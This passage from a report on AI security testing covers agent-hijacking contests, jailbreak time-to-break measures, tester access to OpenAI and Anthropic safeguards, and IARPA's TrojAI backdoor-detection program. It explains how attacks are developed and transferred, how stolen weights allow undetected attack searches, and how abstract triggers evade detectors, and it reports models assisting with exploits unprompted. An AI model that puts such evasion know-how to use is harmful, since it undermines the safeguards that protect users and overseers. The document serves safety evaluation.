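CAISI also recommends reporting the results for each task separately. An average gives the harmless email the same weight as running a malicious script, although the script could let the attacker launch many more attacks.

### A contest with 250,000 attempts

Both bodies also worked with the security company Gray Swan on the results of a public contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against each model.

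That result is less informative than it sounds, because the contestants made about 19,000 attempts per model on average. A model that failed only once in 10,000 attempts would still have had an 85% chance of failing at least once. The differences between models are more useful. CAISI reports that some failed far more often than others.

Attacks that beat the more robust models were also likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A robust model is therefore a good place for both testers and criminals to develop transfer attacks. If testers use attacks developed on a weak model, a strong model will probably look more robust than it is.

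### Open-weight models, tested from the outside

When CAISI assessed Chinese open-weight models, it used the weights only to run the models on its own servers. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, public jailbreaks drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for US models. The attacks were fixed, so the US figures are weak evidence of how those models would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

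By July 2026 CAISI was running tailored attacks on open-weight models as well. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) started with 31 public hijacking attacks, delivered through emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI picked the best attack for each model, task and delivery route on one set of scenarios, then scored it on another. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

An automated system then searched for attacks tailored to each model. CAISI ran the search five times per model and plotted the success rate of the best attack so far against the number of candidates tried. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist the search for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed US models. The curve is more useful than a single percentage because it shows how quickly attacks on each model improve as the search continues. But it covers only one attacker task and one route,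 so it could look different for another task.

The comparison is also between whole products and bare models. CAISI left the US companies' outer filters on and added none to the open-weight models, because someone who hosts a model at home would not have any. The results are useful to a buyer, but they can't show which model is harder to hijack on its own.

Adaptive attackers got past GLM-5.3 in nearly every scenario Kurakin and colleagues tested, so the earlier GLM-5.2's perfect record against public attacks offers little reassurance.

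A jailbreak test also depends on the model refusing in the first place. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit for the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. An attacker who leaves out the malicious purpose therefore needs no jailbreak. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which the two bodies assessed together in 2026, also helped with exploits and offensive operations without objecting.

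### What hours-to-break adds to a success rate

UK AISI often reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a range of harmful requests. It had found one in every system it had tested by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second.

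A success rate would not have shown this improvement, because it measures how well a finished attack works, and the two attacks worked about equally well. The hours measure the effort needed to develop an attack, which matters a great deal if most would-be attackers are impatient or unskilled.

The two measures can also diverge when both are available. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of hidden prompt injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a gain of less than four percentage points. But if attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 for an even chance of success at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. The true numbers are probably different because attackers learn from failures and some scenarios are easier than others. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports robustness by attacker budget directly. A model passes at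 a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI red team that does this work, called time-to-break a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). One reason to agree is that the two times measured different kinds of work. The experts broke the first system with an attack that was already public, but they had to invent one for the second. If someone published the second attack, the next person could use it in minutes until the developer fixed the weakness, so time-to-break applies only to the first attacker.

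The time an attack takes also depends on the topic and the company. For the same model, Davies estimated about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company that reports only the time for its best-guarded topic will give a misleading picture of how well it guards the others.

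More capable models have not been much more robust to attack so far. Using attacks from an earlier public contest with Gray Swan, UK AISI found that a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It attributes improvements in robustness mostly to companies' work on safeguards, such as separate classifiers that detect harmful exchanges.

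Some of that work may have spread beyond biology. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, much longer than the 10 minutes Davies had given for less protected topics. But the models differ, and one result is not enough to show a trend.

Automation makes hours a less reliable measure of attack effort. Human testers had spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's classifiers and fully succeeded only once, but UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated attack that got past them for about $330 and 660,000 queries, using accounts exempt from bans. The $330 excludes months of research, and an ordinary user who triggered so many warnings would probably lose the account. Because hours, money and queries can't be added together, testers have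 to report each one, along with the number of warnings the attack triggered.

### What the companies gave the testers

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described the access they had given. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what UK AISI received for its tests of safeguards against biological misuse:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- versions of the model with some guardrails removed
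- internal policy on what counts as misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the option to switch off some protections and test the others separately

OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts. UK AISI attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. VentureBeat counted seven universal exploits over four rounds of testing on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user.

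Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI similar help. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had details of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, and models with every level of protection from none to full. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one defense after another. They also saw the classifiers' scores in real time. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw.

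In GARD's terms, these were grey-box tests by adaptive attackers. The testers knew the defense in great detail, but neither company mentions giving them weights or gradients. The classifier scores may have largely made up for any lack of weights or gradients, since Mangaokar and colleagues attacked a guard model at least as successfully using its output scores as using its weights.

| Test | Access | Attack tailored to the target? | Effort reported |
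|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, agent hijacking | Running the agent | Yes | Up to 25 tries per attack, no hours |
| Contest with Gray Swan | Running the agents | Yes | Over 250,000 attempts on 13 models |
| CAISI, DeepSeek jailbreaks | Weights, used to host the models | No | None |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 hijacking | Weights, used to host the model | Yes, after 31 public attacks | Number of candidate attacks |
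| UK AISI, OpenAI's safeguards | Queries, safeguard designs, monitors' reasoning, less protected models | Yes | Several months of repeated tests |
| Both bodies, Anthropic's safeguards | Queries, safeguard designs, classifier scores, unprotected models | Yes | No total |

Testers who can read a monitor's reasoning will find its weaknesses faster than a criminal who sees only a refusal, so a criminal would need longer to break the system than they did. UK AISI doesn't state what access its experts had in the two tests that took 10 minutes and seven hours. If they had more access in the second test, the real improvement was larger than 40-fold.

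OpenAI points out that real attackers would lack these advantages. By the end of the work, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and triggered many warnings while developing one. OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught an ordinary user who did the same. This is a reasonable defense of the product, but it makes security depend partly on the system that bans accounts, rather than on the model alone. A test with bans switched off can't measure how well that system works against someone with many accounts.

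CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why testers need to attack the whole product. CAISI found two conventional software vulnerabilities that at first seemed impossible to exploit because of other protections. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the model, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. Someone testing only the model or only the software would have missed this attack. An attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

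### If the attacker held the weights

How hours-to-break changed would depend on what an attacker did with the weights. Someone who runs a private copy has little need for a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model and leave out the outer classifiers. UK AISI found that open-weight models took far less time to break than well-defended closed ones, and the summary published with Davies's talk puts the difference at a factor of 15.

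But open-weight models took about as long to break as closed models from less careful companies. They also took about as long as well-defended models did on less protected topics. Keeping the weights secret therefore gains a company little time unless it also builds good safeguards around the model.

When an attacker has a private copy of a model, a tester should measure how well its safeguards withstand retraining instead of prompting. CAISI didn't do this for GLM-5.2, nor did it test a version with the safeguards removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompts. Misuse could take very little effort, given how quickly Che and colleagues reversed unlearning.

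In October 2026, UK AISI also looked at retraining in an assessment of open-weight models that work with proteins. Developers can remove dangerous data before training these models so that they never learn from it. *Updates on AISI's work* describes this filtering as effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". To get around it, an attacker must at least find data and teach the model something new, whereas trained refusals only hide knowledge the model already has.

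An attacker could also use stolen weights to prepare an attack on the live service. This is closer to GARD's white-box test, because the defense is still in place and the attacker has a full copy of it. Suppose an attack takes 5,000 flagged attempts to develop and the company bans an account after ten flags. An attacker without the weights would need 500 accounts, but one with a copy of the model and its classifiers could make all 5,000 attempts in private and send only the finished attack.

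The number of expert hours might fall much less, because gradients have helped only modestly in attacks on text. The main benefit of having the weights would be that attackers could search unnoticed. That would remove the obstacle OpenAI emphasized, and the published tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards don't show how well the rest of the defense would work without it.

### TrojAI and hidden triggers

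Testers in one US program worked with the weights of language models, although they were looking for sabotage instead of jailbreaks. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the program, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), in 2020. "Trojan" is another name for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) reports the program's final results.

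GARD's poisoning filters worked on training data, but TrojAI's teams got a finished model and had to decide whether someone had tampered with it. This approach suits an organization that downloads a model and never sees the training data. The testers ran the teams' submitted detectors on hidden models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The teams added language models after Meta released the weights of LLaMA in February 2023.

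Weight analysis, one of the two main methods the teams developed, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had clean and tampered examples to compare. On large models, the trace a trojan leaves was too faint to find.

The other method, trigger inversion, works backward from the suspicious behavior to an input that causes it. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two, especially as the models grew, but it takes much more computation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or about 10¹⁴, possible three-token triggers, so a detector needs some way to guide its search.

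An attacker who knows how detectors work can choose a trigger they aren't built to look for, even though the attacker moves first, as with poisoned data, which should help the detector. In a language model, the trigger might be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase, so a program searching for a string of tokens has no single string to find. Reese and colleagues conclude that such triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large models. This is a worse result than the ones for jailbreaks, where testers know when they have succeeded. When a detector finds nothing, testers can't tell whether the model is clean or the detector missed the trigger.

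Some models also have weaknesses that nobody planted. If every cow in a model's training images stands on grass, the model may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a trojan. The teams called these weaknesses "natural trojans". They make it harder to prove sabotage, though methods for finding trojans can also help developers find and repair ordinary flaws.

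IARPA extended the program in 2022 to work on removing trojans as well as finding them. The teams could weaken a trojan but couldn't be sure of removing it completely without harming the model's normal performance. Reese and colleagues therefore advise organizations to combine precautions, including checks on where a model came from, filters while it runs and a dedicated red team that tests it before critical use. DARPA's newer program, SABER, has a red team of this kind but excludes language models.
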